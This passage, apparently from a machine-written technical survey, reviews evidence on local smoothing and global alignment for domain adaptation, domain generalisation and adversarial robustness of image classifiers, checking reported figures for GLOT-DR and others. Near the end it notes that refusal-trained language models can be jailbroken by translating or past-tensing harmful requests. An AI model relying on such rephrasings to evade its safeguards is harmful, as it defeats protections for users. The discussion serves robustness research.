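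To first order, separate perturbations add the average size of the gradients to the loss, while a shared perturbation adds the size of the average gradient. For a domain $e$, the two penalties are

$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_e[\nabla_x\ell]\big\|_*.$$

If two examples have gradients of $+1$ and $-1$, the first penalty is $\epsilon$ and the second is zero, because no single move raises both losses.

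The link with invariant learning is easy to derive for a linear classifier with score $\theta\cdot x+b$. The gradient of its loss with respect to the input is $\theta$ times the derivative with respect to the intercept $b$. With $R_e$ for the average loss in domain $e$, the shared penalty is therefore

$$\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\,\Big|\frac{\partial R_e}{\partial b}\Big|,$$

which is zero when $b$ is already the best intercept for that domain. Suppose beach pictures of both species are more common in one domain than in another. A classifier that associates beaches with tortoises will answer "tortoise" too often in the first domain, so the best intercept differs between the two and the penalty cannot be zero in both. A classifier that uses only the shell can have the same best intercept in each.

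The shared penalty can still miss a correlation that changes between domains. Suppose the two species are equally common and the background matches the species in 90% of pictures in one domain and 80% in another, with mismatches split evenly between the species. The best intercept for a symmetric linear classifier is then zero in both domains, so the penalty does not discourage using the background. Invariant risk minimisation, the best-known method of invariant learning, usually checks the scale of the classifier's output instead. This can detect the difference because the best scale is larger where the background is more reliable.

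Xin and colleagues report that domain-wise training improved results under both diversity shifts and correlation shifts. It needs examples from several domains, labelled by domain. With these, the perturbation can depend on the average behaviour of a whole domain, which PGD training and TRADES do not use.

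## Evidence from domain adaptation and domain generalisation

If local and global regularisation have different effects, a network trained with both should outperform one trained with either alone. Phan and colleagues made this comparison for GLOT-DR on Office-31, a set of 4,110 pictures of everyday objects in 31 classes. The pictures come from the Amazon website, a webcam and a DSLR camera, and each ordered pair of these three domains is one adaptation task, giving six in total.

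### Removing one term at a time

The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.1% |
| Virtual adversarial training on inputs | 80.6% |
| Virtual adversarial training on features | 83.0% |
| Global term only (GOT-DR) | 84.3% |
| Local term only (LOT-DR) | 85.4% |
| Both terms (GLOT-DR) | 87.8% |

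The global term alone improves on training without adaptation by 8.2 points, and the local term alone by 9.3. When the other term is already present, the global term adds only 2.4 points and the local term 3.5. The two terms, which both learn from the unlabelled target images, therefore seem to correct many of the same errors.

Whether the local-only or the global-only version is more accurate depends on the number of perturbed samples per anchor. Phan and colleagues varied this number from 1 to 16, and accuracy rose steadily both with and without the global term. The local-only version was more accurate from two samples onwards, so with one sample its accuracy was no higher than 84.3%, at most 1.3 points above virtual adversarial training on features. Much of the local term's lead therefore comes from drawing several samples, which also takes more computation.

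These results do not contradict the argument that smoothing around source points misses a distant target, because the local-only version also smooths the classifier around the target pictures, and in feature space. A ball in feature space can contain the features of pictures that differ greatly in their pixels, which may be why virtual adversarial training did 2.4 points better on features than on inputs. A direct test of the argument would smooth around the source pictures alone, but the comparison does not include such a version.

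Alignment may also be able to achieve more than the global-only version does. Phan and colleagues list DeepJDOT, which uses the same kind of transport term, at 86.2%, 1.9 points above their own global-only version. DeepJDOT uses the true source labels in that term, which may explain part of the difference. With DeepJDOT as the global-only reference, the local term adds 1.6 points instead of 3.5.

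### How strong the competing methods were

Phan and colleagues followed the training set-up of *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017), which introduced CDAN. Ordinary domain-adversarial training gives the domain classifier only the features. CDAN instead gives it the product of every feature and every class probability, which makes differences between the domains within a class easier to detect. Since the network computes its predictions from the features, the products add no constraint once the feature distributions match exactly. CDAN can therefore still match two clusters with the wrong labels, as ordinary alignment can.

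A variant called CDAN+E gives more weight to confident predictions. The weight is $1+e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the prediction's entropy. With 31 classes, it ranges from about 1.03 for a uniform prediction to 2 for a certain one. CDAN+E reached 87.7% on Office-31, but Phan and colleagues list only the plain version, at 86.6%. The table compares the task scores of CDAN+E and GLOT-DR with those Phan and colleagues give for DeepJDOT.

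| Source and target | DeepJDOT | CDAN+E | GLOT-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to webcam | 88.9% | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| DSLR to webcam | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Webcam to DSLR | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon to DSLR | 88.2% | 92.9% | 90.6% |
| DSLR to Amazon | 72.1% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Webcam to Amazon | 70.1% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| Mean of the six | 86.2% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The six GLOT-DR scores average 87.5%, not the 87.8% that Phan and colleagues report. The 87.5% average is slightly below that of CDAN+E, an alignment method without local smoothing. GLOT-DR's largest gain over DeepJDOT is on the Amazon-to-webcam task. It does worse than DeepJDOT on the two tasks with Amazon as the target, which are the hardest.

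The comparison table also contains copying errors. The row that Phan and colleagues label DANN, the domain-adversarial network, matches the CDAN paper's scores for another method, RTN. The row labelled JAN matches the CDAN paper's scores for DANN, so it lists 82.2% where that paper gives JAN 84.3%. These errors do not affect the comparison between versions of GLOT-DR, but they make some competing methods look weaker than they were.

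The same network can also score higher than it did in the older results. *Domain-Guided Conditional Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports new results for several methods on Office-31, again with ResNet-50.

| Training | CDAN paper | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| DANN | 82.2% | 86.3% |
| CDAN | 86.6% | 88.3% |

The gain from DANN is about 6 points in both columns, which supports the value of alignment when target images are available. But the later CDAN result exceeds GLOT-DR's reported average. SDAT, which combines domain-adversarial training with a search for weights where small changes barely raise the classification loss, reached 89.3%. This suggests that smoothing can improve on alignment alone, although SDAT smooths the loss with respect to the weights rather than the output with respect to the inputs.

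The baseline also affects how much the two GLOT-DR terms appear to overlap. With a baseline of 80.4% instead of 76.1%, the global term alone would add about 4 points, the local term alone about 5, and both together 7.4, so the apparent overlap would shrink from 5.8 points to about 1.6. This calculation mixes results from two training set-ups, so it shows only how uncertain each term's individual contribution is. The gains from adding a second term do not depend on this baseline.

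Phan and colleagues do not report how much their Office-31 results varied between runs. For CDAN and CDAN+E, the reported uncertainty over three runs was at most 0.4 points per task. If GLOT-DR varied as little, a difference of 2.4 points in the six-task average would be much larger than the variation between runs, but the 0.2-point difference from CDAN+E would not.

On ImageCLEF-DA, which has 12 classes and 600 images in each of three domains, GLOT-DR averaged 90.4%. The next best method was ETD, another transport-based method, at 89.7%. Phan and colleagues did not test GLOT-DR without either term on this dataset, so the result adds no evidence about how much each contributes. Their scores for a method called DAN are almost identical to those without adaptation, and DAN's average should be 82.5% instead of 80.7%.

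### Local regularisation with a single source domain

Learning from one source domain is a harder test for local regularisation, because training uses no target data. Phan and colleagues write that GLOT-DR "downgrades exactly" to its local version in this setting, so these tests provide no evidence for global regularisation.

The first test used a small network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit sets: SVHN, MNIST-M, SYN (synthetic digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from mail). The scores for ADA and ME-ADA are copied from *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (2020). All scores are averages over ten runs.

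| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.0% | 56.0% | 43.9% | 79.9% | 52.9% |
| ADA | 35.7% | 58.7% | 47.2% | 80.4% | 55.5% |
| ME-ADA | 42.0% | 64.0% | 49.8% | 79.1% | 58.7% |
| ME-ADA, Bayesian version | 42.6% | 63.3% | 50.4% | 81.0% | 59.3% |
| GLOT-DR, four samples | 43.1% | 68.4% | 50.5% | 82.5% | 61.1% |

The Bayesian version learns a distribution over the network's weights, which gives a better estimate of the network's uncertainty. Phan and colleagues leave this version out of their comparison, and including it reduces GLOT-DR's lead from 2.4 points to 1.8.

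The lead over standard ME-ADA is unlikely to be due to chance. The averages varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.79 points for GLOT-DR and 1.12 for ME-ADA. Over ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79^2}{10}+\frac{1.12^2}{10}}\approx0.43,$$

so 2.4 points is more than five standard errors. The benefit of drawing more samples is much less clear here than on Office-31. GLOT-DR averaged 60.8% with one sample per image and 61.1% with four, a difference of less than one standard error.

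Local regularisation improved on plain training by 8.2 points, which shows that it can help well outside the source domain. But accuracy on the SVHN house numbers is still 43%, so most of the shift from MNIST remains uncorrected.

The second test used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five strengths. GLOT-DR averaged 83.7% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80.5% for ME-ADA and 71.0% for plain training. On CIFAR-100-C, the averages were 55.7%, 52.3% and 44.4% respectively. GLOT-DR's lead over ME-ADA varied considerably between networks.

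| Network | Epochs, ME-ADA and GLOT-DR | CIFAR-10-C, ME-ADA and GLOT-DR | CIFAR-100-C, ME-ADA and GLOT-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 100 and 150 | 78.2% and 82.5% | 51.2% and 54.8% |
| DenseNet | 200 and 250 | 76.9% and 83.6% | 47.8% and 53.2% |
| WideResNet | 100 and 150 | 83.3% and 84.4% | 52.8% and 56.5% |
| ResNeXt | 200 and 250 | 83.4% and 84.5% | 57.3% and 58.4% |

Every network was trained for 50 more epochs with GLOT-DR than with ME-ADA. On CIFAR-10-C, GLOT-DR led by only 1.1 points for the two strongest networks. Longer training could account for some of the improvement, and a fair comparison would use the same number of epochs for both methods. Phan and colleagues also don't report how much the results varied between runs on this test.

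The other scores vary greatly among local methods. Ordinary adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by only 1.8 points over plain training, while ADA raised it by 4.1. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and uses no adversarial search, raised it by 5.5.

In both tests, the perturbed images stay in the training set after they stop being worst cases, so the gains may come partly from more varied training images, not only from smoothness around each point. Neither test includes a comparison with fresh perturbations at every step, which would help separate the two effects.

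### Several sources and few labels

PACS is the only domain generalisation test in which Phan and colleagues could use the global term. They tested an ImageNet-pretrained AlexNet on each of the four PACS styles in turn. GLOT-DR averaged 73.5% accuracy, followed by MetaReg at 72.6% and ME-ADA at 72.2%. MetaReg learns a penalty on the classifier's weights from the differences between source domains. AGG, which trains on all the source pictures together without a special penalty, reached 68.7%.

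| Test domain | AGG | MetaReg | Epi-FCR | ME-ADA | GLOT-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.4% | 69.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| Cartoon | 66.1% | 70.4% | 72.3% | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Photo | 88.5% | 91.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| Sketch | 56.6% | 59.2% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 65.4% |

Phan and colleagues say that GLOT-DR beats the baselines in three of the four domains. It does beat ME-ADA in three, but it beats every listed method only on sketches, where it leads Epi-FCR, which trains parts of the network on unfamiliar domains, by only 0.4 points.

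The GLOT-DR paper does not include a PACS test without the global term, so it does not measure that term's contribution. The 1.3-point difference between GLOT-DR and ME-ADA does not isolate this contribution, because GLOT-DR also creates new perturbations for every batch and uses domain labels, which ME-ADA does not need. The global term may still have had a noticeable effect despite its initial weight of 0.00003, compared with 50 for the local term, because squared distances between AlexNet features can be far larger than divergences between predictions.

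The PACS results have no reported spread. If scores varied between runs as much as GLOT-DR's digit averages did, with a standard deviation of 0.79, the difference between two single runs of equally good methods would have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a lead of 0.9 points could easily arise by chance.

Adding the global term to the local version also raised accuracy by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 with only 1,000 or 4,000 labelled images, although it made epochs 25% longer, as mentioned earlier. But the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, so this gain is not evidence about domain shift. The term probably helps here by making the network give similar features to the few labelled images, which it sees repeatedly, and the much larger unlabelled set.

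In another test with few labels, GLOT-DR beat the local sampling method of Nguyen-Duc and colleagues at every number of samples. The older method's accuracy peaked at 88.3% with four samples per image and fell to 87.2% with eight, compared with 89.4% for GLOT-DR with eight. Since GLOT-DR includes both local and global terms, the comparison does not show whether the global term prevented a similar decline.

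### Plain training as a competitor

Baseline strength is a general problem in domain generalisation, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test set-up for seven datasets. They compared plain training with eight algorithms, including four that align features: DANN, a version of DANN that aligns within classes, CORAL, and MMD, which matches distributions with a kernel-based distance. They trained 45,900 networks.

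They first compared their plain training with the best published results they had found. These figures are a historical baseline from 2020.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | Plain training in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithms, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50. They also augmented the training images with varied crops, flips, colour changes and greyscale. In a more controlled comparison, they ran all nine algorithms with the same networks, augmentation and hyperparameter search, and plain training again performed as well as the best methods.

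On PACS, plain training of ResNet-50 reached 85.7%, 12.2 points above GLOT-DR with AlexNet. The methods that Phan and colleagues compared on AlexNet differed by at most 6.1 points. The stronger network and augmentation therefore made more difference than the choice of method, though these results do not show how GLOT-DR would perform on ResNet-50.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The learner has no target data, so it cannot simply choose the settings that do best on the target. They compare three rules:

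- Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from all the training domains.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings that do best on the omitted domains, and retrain on all of them.
- Choose with labelled data from the target domain, which gives an "oracle" result that is not a valid test of generalisation.

The rule for selecting hyperparameter settings can change a score by as much as a typical difference between methods. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, but their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. Reporting the best of the 20 on the target test set would raise the score by about 1.9 points on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore gave every algorithm 20 random settings for each test domain and repeated the entire study, including the search, three times.

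DomainBed does not show whether local smoothing helps, since none of the nine algorithms smooths the model around each input. One is called DRO, but it gives more weight to domains with a higher loss and does not move inputs within a Wasserstein ball.

### Alignment with stronger baselines

*Moment Alignment* (2025) later used the same protocol to compare plain training and CORAL with Fishr and CMA, two methods that match derivatives of the loss, rather than features, across domains. It selected the settings for all four methods using held-out data from the training domains.

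| Dataset | Plain | CORAL | Fishr | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| VLCS | 77.2% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 77.9% |

No method beats plain training by more than 0.7 points, and CORAL is 0.8 points worse on VLCS, a dataset of photographs from four collections. Colored MNIST shows one reason matching feature distributions may not help. It divides digits into two classes and colours each image to match its class 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. When the third domain is the target, all four methods score between 10.0% and 10.6%, about what a classifier relying entirely on colour would score.

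An alignment term can permit a classifier that uses only colour. If the classes are equally common, each colour appears in half of the images in both training domains. A network whose features contain only the colour then has the same feature distribution in both domains, so its alignment term is zero. Colour predicts the label for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but matching the features alone cannot detect this difference. The network classifies 85% of the training images correctly on average, but only about 10% of the target images.

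Other recent results favour alignment. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) proposes RC-ALIGN, which aligns the features of each class across domains while training the model to adapt to new ones. The paper reports that RC-ALIGN had the highest average accuracy on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations. Its average was 3.8 points higher than MLDG's, which also trains the model to adapt but has no alignment term.

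RC-ALIGN is better evidence for alignment within classes than for matching whole domains. But RC-ALIGN and MLDG are separate methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of alignment less well than removing only the alignment term from RC-ALIGN would. The gain may also depend on combining alignment with practice in adaptation.

Large pretrained models complicate such tests further. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) notes that, without further training, these models do well on datasets such as DomainNet, which contains photographs, drawings and other styles. If pretraining included many sketches, leaving sketches out of the later training no longer makes them an unseen domain. The paper considers robust fine-tuning, which tries to preserve what the model learned in pretraining, a more suitable test for such models. It also observes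 that many domain generalisation methods do not consistently beat plain training under fair model selection, while combining several models often brings large improvements.

### Alignment and flatness in one benchmark

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an alignment method and a smoothing method under the same conditions. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, includes 7,402 networks and 95 tasks, and covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, chose the settings that performed best on held-out source data, and averaged the results over several random seeds.

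JAT, the alignment method, uses gradient reversal to make the features of each kind of input, and the combined features, similar across domains. CMRF looks for flat regions of the loss, where small changes barely raise it. It tries to make the representations of different kinds of input comparably flat, and transfers information from the combined features to the branch for each kind. CMRF is a form of smoothing, but it does not limit how much the output changes within a fixed radius of each input.

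| Task and inputs | Plain | JAT | CMRF | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens: video, sound and motion | 63.0% | 65.9% | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons: video, sound and motion | 67.9% | 69.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults: vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment: video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 75.2% |

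The action networks started from models pretrained on large collections of video and sound, and the sentiment task used text features from the pretrained language model BERT. The motor task used a small four-layer network. The last column gives results for networks trained on labelled target data, as an estimate of what is achievable.

Dong and colleagues also tested the action networks with each pair of inputs, bringing the total to ten averages over several source domains. Both methods beat plain training on all ten, and CMRF beat JAT on eight. But eight of the ten averages come from the same two action datasets, so the ten results are not independent. The results suggest that smoothing can be at least as useful as alignment when no target data are available, although smoothing may not have caused the gains alone, because CMRF has other components.

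Dong and colleagues describe the two methods' improvements over plain training as marginal, which fits the sentiment task (gains of less than 1 point) better than the kitchen videos (gains of 2.6 to 4.1 points). The remaining gap to networks trained on the target is more striking, since CMRF closed only 3.5 of the 23.8 points between them and plain training on actions by humans, animals and cartoons.

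No method was best in every test. MBCD, which trains a model partly to imitate a running average of itself, was best on the kitchen videos for two of the three pairs of inputs. On the motor data, it was the worst, slightly below plain training. Every method also lost substantial accuracy when the inputs were corrupted or one kind of input was missing. A gain on one domain shift is therefore weak evidence that a method will help on another.

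### When the source predicts the label

Text classification provides a harder case for alignment. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the relation between a text's origin and its label changes. For example, notes that mention drug use might be common at one hospital and rare at another in the training data, and the pattern might later reverse. A model that recognises each hospital's writing style can use that style as a spurious feature to predict whether a note mentions drug use.

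The models were trained on equal numbers of texts from two sources, with the two labels equally common overall. In one source, 80% of the training texts were positive, compared with 20% in the other. These percentages were swapped in the test data.

The earlier bound for unequal class proportions applies here too. If the feature distributions of the two sources matched exactly, the two error rates would add up to at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the average error on the training texts would be at least 30%. Tan and colleagues derive a condition that avoids this conflict by requiring predictions to be independent of the source within each class.

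Each algorithm was tried with 16 random settings on each dataset, and the best setting was run with five random seeds. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, where a group is a combination of source and label. The datasets are hate speech, clinical notes on drug use (SHAC), and hospital notes used to predict death (MIMIC-Location).

| Training | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | Hate speech | Average |
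|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| CORAL | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| MMD | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| DANN | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Each of the four alignment methods has an average score within 0.01 of that of plain training. Aligning within classes fits the theory, but the method that does this gained 0.04 on SHAC and lost 0.06 on hate speech. Its adversarial classifier only approximates the match, which may leave enough information about the source for the model to use.

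Downsampling discards training texts until the source no longer predicts the label. It raised the average by 0.08 with less data and no penalty on the features. Tan and colleagues could remove the correlation this way because they knew the source of every training text and had examples of each label from both sources.

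## Evidence on adversarial robustness in image classifiers and language models

In the tests so far, the target data came from a new place, style or source. Several defences against adversarial attacks use the same alignment terms, but with clean images as the source domain and attacked copies of those images, generated during training, as the target domain.

### Clean and adversarial images as two domains

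An adversarial image lies within the perturbation radius of its original, so the clean and adversarial distributions are close in pixel space, but they can be far apart inside the network. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which perturbations grew from layer to layer. For example, a change that doubled at each of ten layers would end up 1,024 times as large.

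Unlike an ordinary target domain, this one is labelled, because every adversarial image keeps the label of its original image. It also changes at every training step, because the attack depends on the current network.

To save computation, Song and colleagues train on a single-step attack like that of Goodfellow and colleagues. It finds only one corner of the ball around each image, and the network may learn to resist that corner and little else. They compare this to domain adaptation with too few target samples. Their method, ATDA, adds an alignment penalty on the logits, which are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. With $\mu$ and $C$ for the mean and covariance of the logits in a clean batch $D$ and an adversarial batch $A$, and $k$ for the number of classes, the main part of the penalty is

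$$\frac1k\,\|\mu_D-\mu_A\|_1+\frac1{k^2}\,\|C_D-C_A\|_1.$$

Two batches can have the same mean and covariance even if the attack has swapped the classes, so a further term pulls each image towards the centre of its own class. If an image lies at distance $a$ from its own centre and $b$ from another, the term for that pair is $\ln(1+e^{a-b})$. This is 0.13 when $a=1$ and $b=3$, and 2.13 when $a=3$ and $b=1$.

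The table shows how accuracy changed from single-step adversarial training to ATDA. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and radius | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 90.9% to 85.5% | 88.8% to 78.2% | 7.4% to 68.6% |
| SVHN, 0.02 | 86.6% to 82.9% | 52.1% to 57.2% | 44.4% to 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.2% to 84.8% | 52.4% to 60.7% | 49.5% to 58.1% |
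| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 58.7% to 61.6% | 17.7% to 29.3% | 18.0% to 26.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the network without alignment resisted the single-step attack but almost no others. Song and colleagues fixed most of this without alignment by training with PGD, which searches more thoroughly for adversarial examples. The network then reached 76.5% accuracy under the PGD attack, and adding alignment lowered this to 75.5%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, alignment still improved PGD training by about 7 points. On SVHN, both versions failed to train, with 19.6% accuracy on clean images and under every attack.

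The mean and covariance terms accounted for most of the improvement, while the class term had a less stable effect across datasets. The mean and covariance terms are global in form because they compare whole batches, but their effect is partly local, as expected from the earlier result that the clean-to-adversarial distance cannot exceed the average change around each point. Song and colleagues measured the average length of the loss gradient at clean test images, which indicates how fast the loss rises nearby. ATDA reduced this average from 5.52 to 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST and from 1.61 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10.

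They also report that the distance between the mean logits of clean and PGD-attacked images on Fashion-MNIST fell from 2.909 to 0.019. This figure is harder to interpret because dividing all logits by 100 would reduce the distance a hundredfold without changing any decisions.

The accuracy figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find more errors. The radius on CIFAR-10 was also 4/255, half the usual 8/255.

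### Feature scattering under AutoAttack

Feature scattering, the 2019 method of Zhang and Wang described earlier, also uses the transport distance between clean and adversarial batches to choose the perturbations. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.6%, compared with 47.04% for PGD adversarial training.

The order reversed under a stronger test, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each new defence. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

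1. The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the radius and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point found. It maximises the cross-entropy loss.
2. The second attack uses the same search with a different loss and aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
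3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients.

The second loss avoids a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose the logits of a correctly classified image are 5, 3 and 1. The true class has a probability of 0.87, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is large enough to guide a search. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes no decision, but the remaining probability falls to about $10^{-87}$. A computer working in single precision rounds this to zero, so the gradient vanishes and the search cannot move. Croce and Hein instead divide the gap between the true class and its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In its simplest form, for an image with true class $y$, their loss is

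$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. It equals $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$ before and after the multiplication.

They measured the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

| Test | Feature scattering | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.98% | 87.14% |
| Robust accuracy in the original paper | 60.6% | 47.04% |
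| Cross-entropy search | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| Search with the new loss, nine targets | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 38.48% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 36.64% | 44.04% |

Feature scattering had a published lead of 13.6 points over PGD adversarial training, but trailed it by 7.4 points under the full ensemble of attacks. The cross-entropy search alone was nearly as effective as the ensemble against PGD adversarial training, but it overestimated the robustness of feature scattering by almost 28 points. In a separate run, an untargeted attack using the new loss left feature scattering with 48.96% robust accuracy. The change of loss therefore explains roughly half of the 28-point gap, and targeting each wrong class in turn explains most of the rest.

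Square Attack, which does not use gradients, found more errors in the feature-scattering network than the cross-entropy search did. In the network trained with PGD adversarial training, it found far fewer than the cross-entropy search. When a search without gradients finds more errors than one that uses them, the gradients are probably misleading, and the network may resist one method of attack without being robust.

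These results are evidence against using a batch-wide distance to choose the training perturbations, at least in this form. They do not isolate the transport distance as the cause, because the comparison is between two finished networks. Feature scattering was not an unusual case. Croce and Hein tested 49 models with deterministic defences, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, with a difference of more than 10 points for 13.

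### GLOT-DR and SAT on CIFAR-10

The GLOT-DR results are more reliable in this respect, because Phan and colleagues used AutoAttack themselves. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked all 10,000 test images at a radius of 8/255. The comparison includes SAT, a 2021 defence by Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch that also uses optimal transport, and two versions of adversarial distributional training (ADT), which learns a distribution of perturbations around each image. The last column shows results against B&B, an attack that starts from the result of a short PGD attack and searches along the decision boundary.

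| Training | AutoAttack | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | B&B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOT-DR | 49.94% | 84.13% | 53.18% | 49.40% |
| TRADES | 49.77% | 81.64% | 53.11% | 49.02% |
| PGD adversarial training | 49.00% | 83.36% | 52.21% | 48.50% |
| SAT | 48.80% | 83.45% | 51.37% | 49.40% |
| ADT-EXP | 45.80% | 83.02% | 45.80% | 46.50% |
| ADT-EXPAM | 44.50% | 84.11% | 46.10% | 45.83% |

GLOT-DR's lead over TRADES under AutoAttack is 0.17 points, or 17 test images. The table doesn't show variation between runs, but Phan and colleagues also list earlier results for TRADES and PGD adversarial training in the same setting. TRADES scored 49.06% in the earlier results and 49.77% in their own run, while PGD adversarial training scored 48.51% and 49.00%. Repeating a method can therefore change the result by several times GLOT-DR's lead.

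The advantage in clean accuracy is larger. GLOT-DR's clean accuracy is 2.49 points higher than that of TRADES at about the same robust accuracy, while the two TRADES results differ by only 0.19 points in clean accuracy. Phan and colleagues also describe the methods as equally robust, with GLOT-DR performing better on benign examples. However, TRADES has a weight that trades clean accuracy for robustness, and the comparison uses only one setting of it. A fairer test would vary the weight to see whether TRADES can reach 84% clean accuracy without losing robustness.

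GLOT-DR scores 0.77 points higher than PGD adversarial training on clean images and 0.94 points higher under AutoAttack. Both gains are small, and the gain on clean images is slightly smaller than the 0.84-point difference between the two results for PGD adversarial training itself.

Phan and colleagues do not report a robustness test without the global term, so these results do not show how much aligning perturbed with clean images contributes. The gain could come from the local term, which draws several perturbations per image, or from adding the loss on the true label to the search. SAT provides only indirect evidence on transport-based defences. It scored 0.2 points below PGD adversarial training under AutoAttack and 0.9 points above it under B&B.

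### RobustBench and the effect of more data

Comparing gains this small requires a common test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every submitted model at fixed radii, such as 8/255 in the maximum norm for CIFAR-10. It excludes models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models with randomised outputs and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust. The leaderboard also flags results that look unreliable, accepts stronger attacks from outside contributors and lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each model.

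These three models ranked highest for CIFAR-10 in a version of the leaderboard with entries up to March 2021. They are a historical baseline, since the leaderboard remains open to new entries.

| Network | Additional training images | Clean | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | Synthetic | 88.50% | 64.58% |

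In 2021, the best model was already 16.6 points ahead of GLOT-DR's later result of 49.94%. This gap is weak evidence about GLOT-DR as a method, because the leading models were much larger and had more training images. The differences between the ResNet-18 methods are small by comparison, with only 1.14 points between the best and worst of PGD adversarial training, TRADES, SAT and GLOT-DR under AutoAttack.

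Croce and Hein also found that the most robust networks in their tests used variations of adversarial training, and that additional data clearly improved robustness. The highest CIFAR-10 result in their comparison, 59.53%, came from an adversarially trained network with more data.

Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. A model can score high on the leaderboard and still fail when an image's background changes.

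### Two sources of error in language models

More data help because adversarial training protects a model only near its training points. This limit is easy to see in language models trained to refuse harmful requests, since people can phrase the same request in countless ways. A model may resist an elaborate prompt designed to get a harmful answer and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

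Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute such failures to a neglected part of the robust risk. Let $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ be the expected worst-case loss over all relevant prompts and responses, and $R_{\mathrm{emp}}$ the average worst-case loss over the training set. Training does not see even $R_{\mathrm{emp}}$, only the average loss $R_{\mathrm{found}}$ at the perturbations that its search finds. The two errors can be written as

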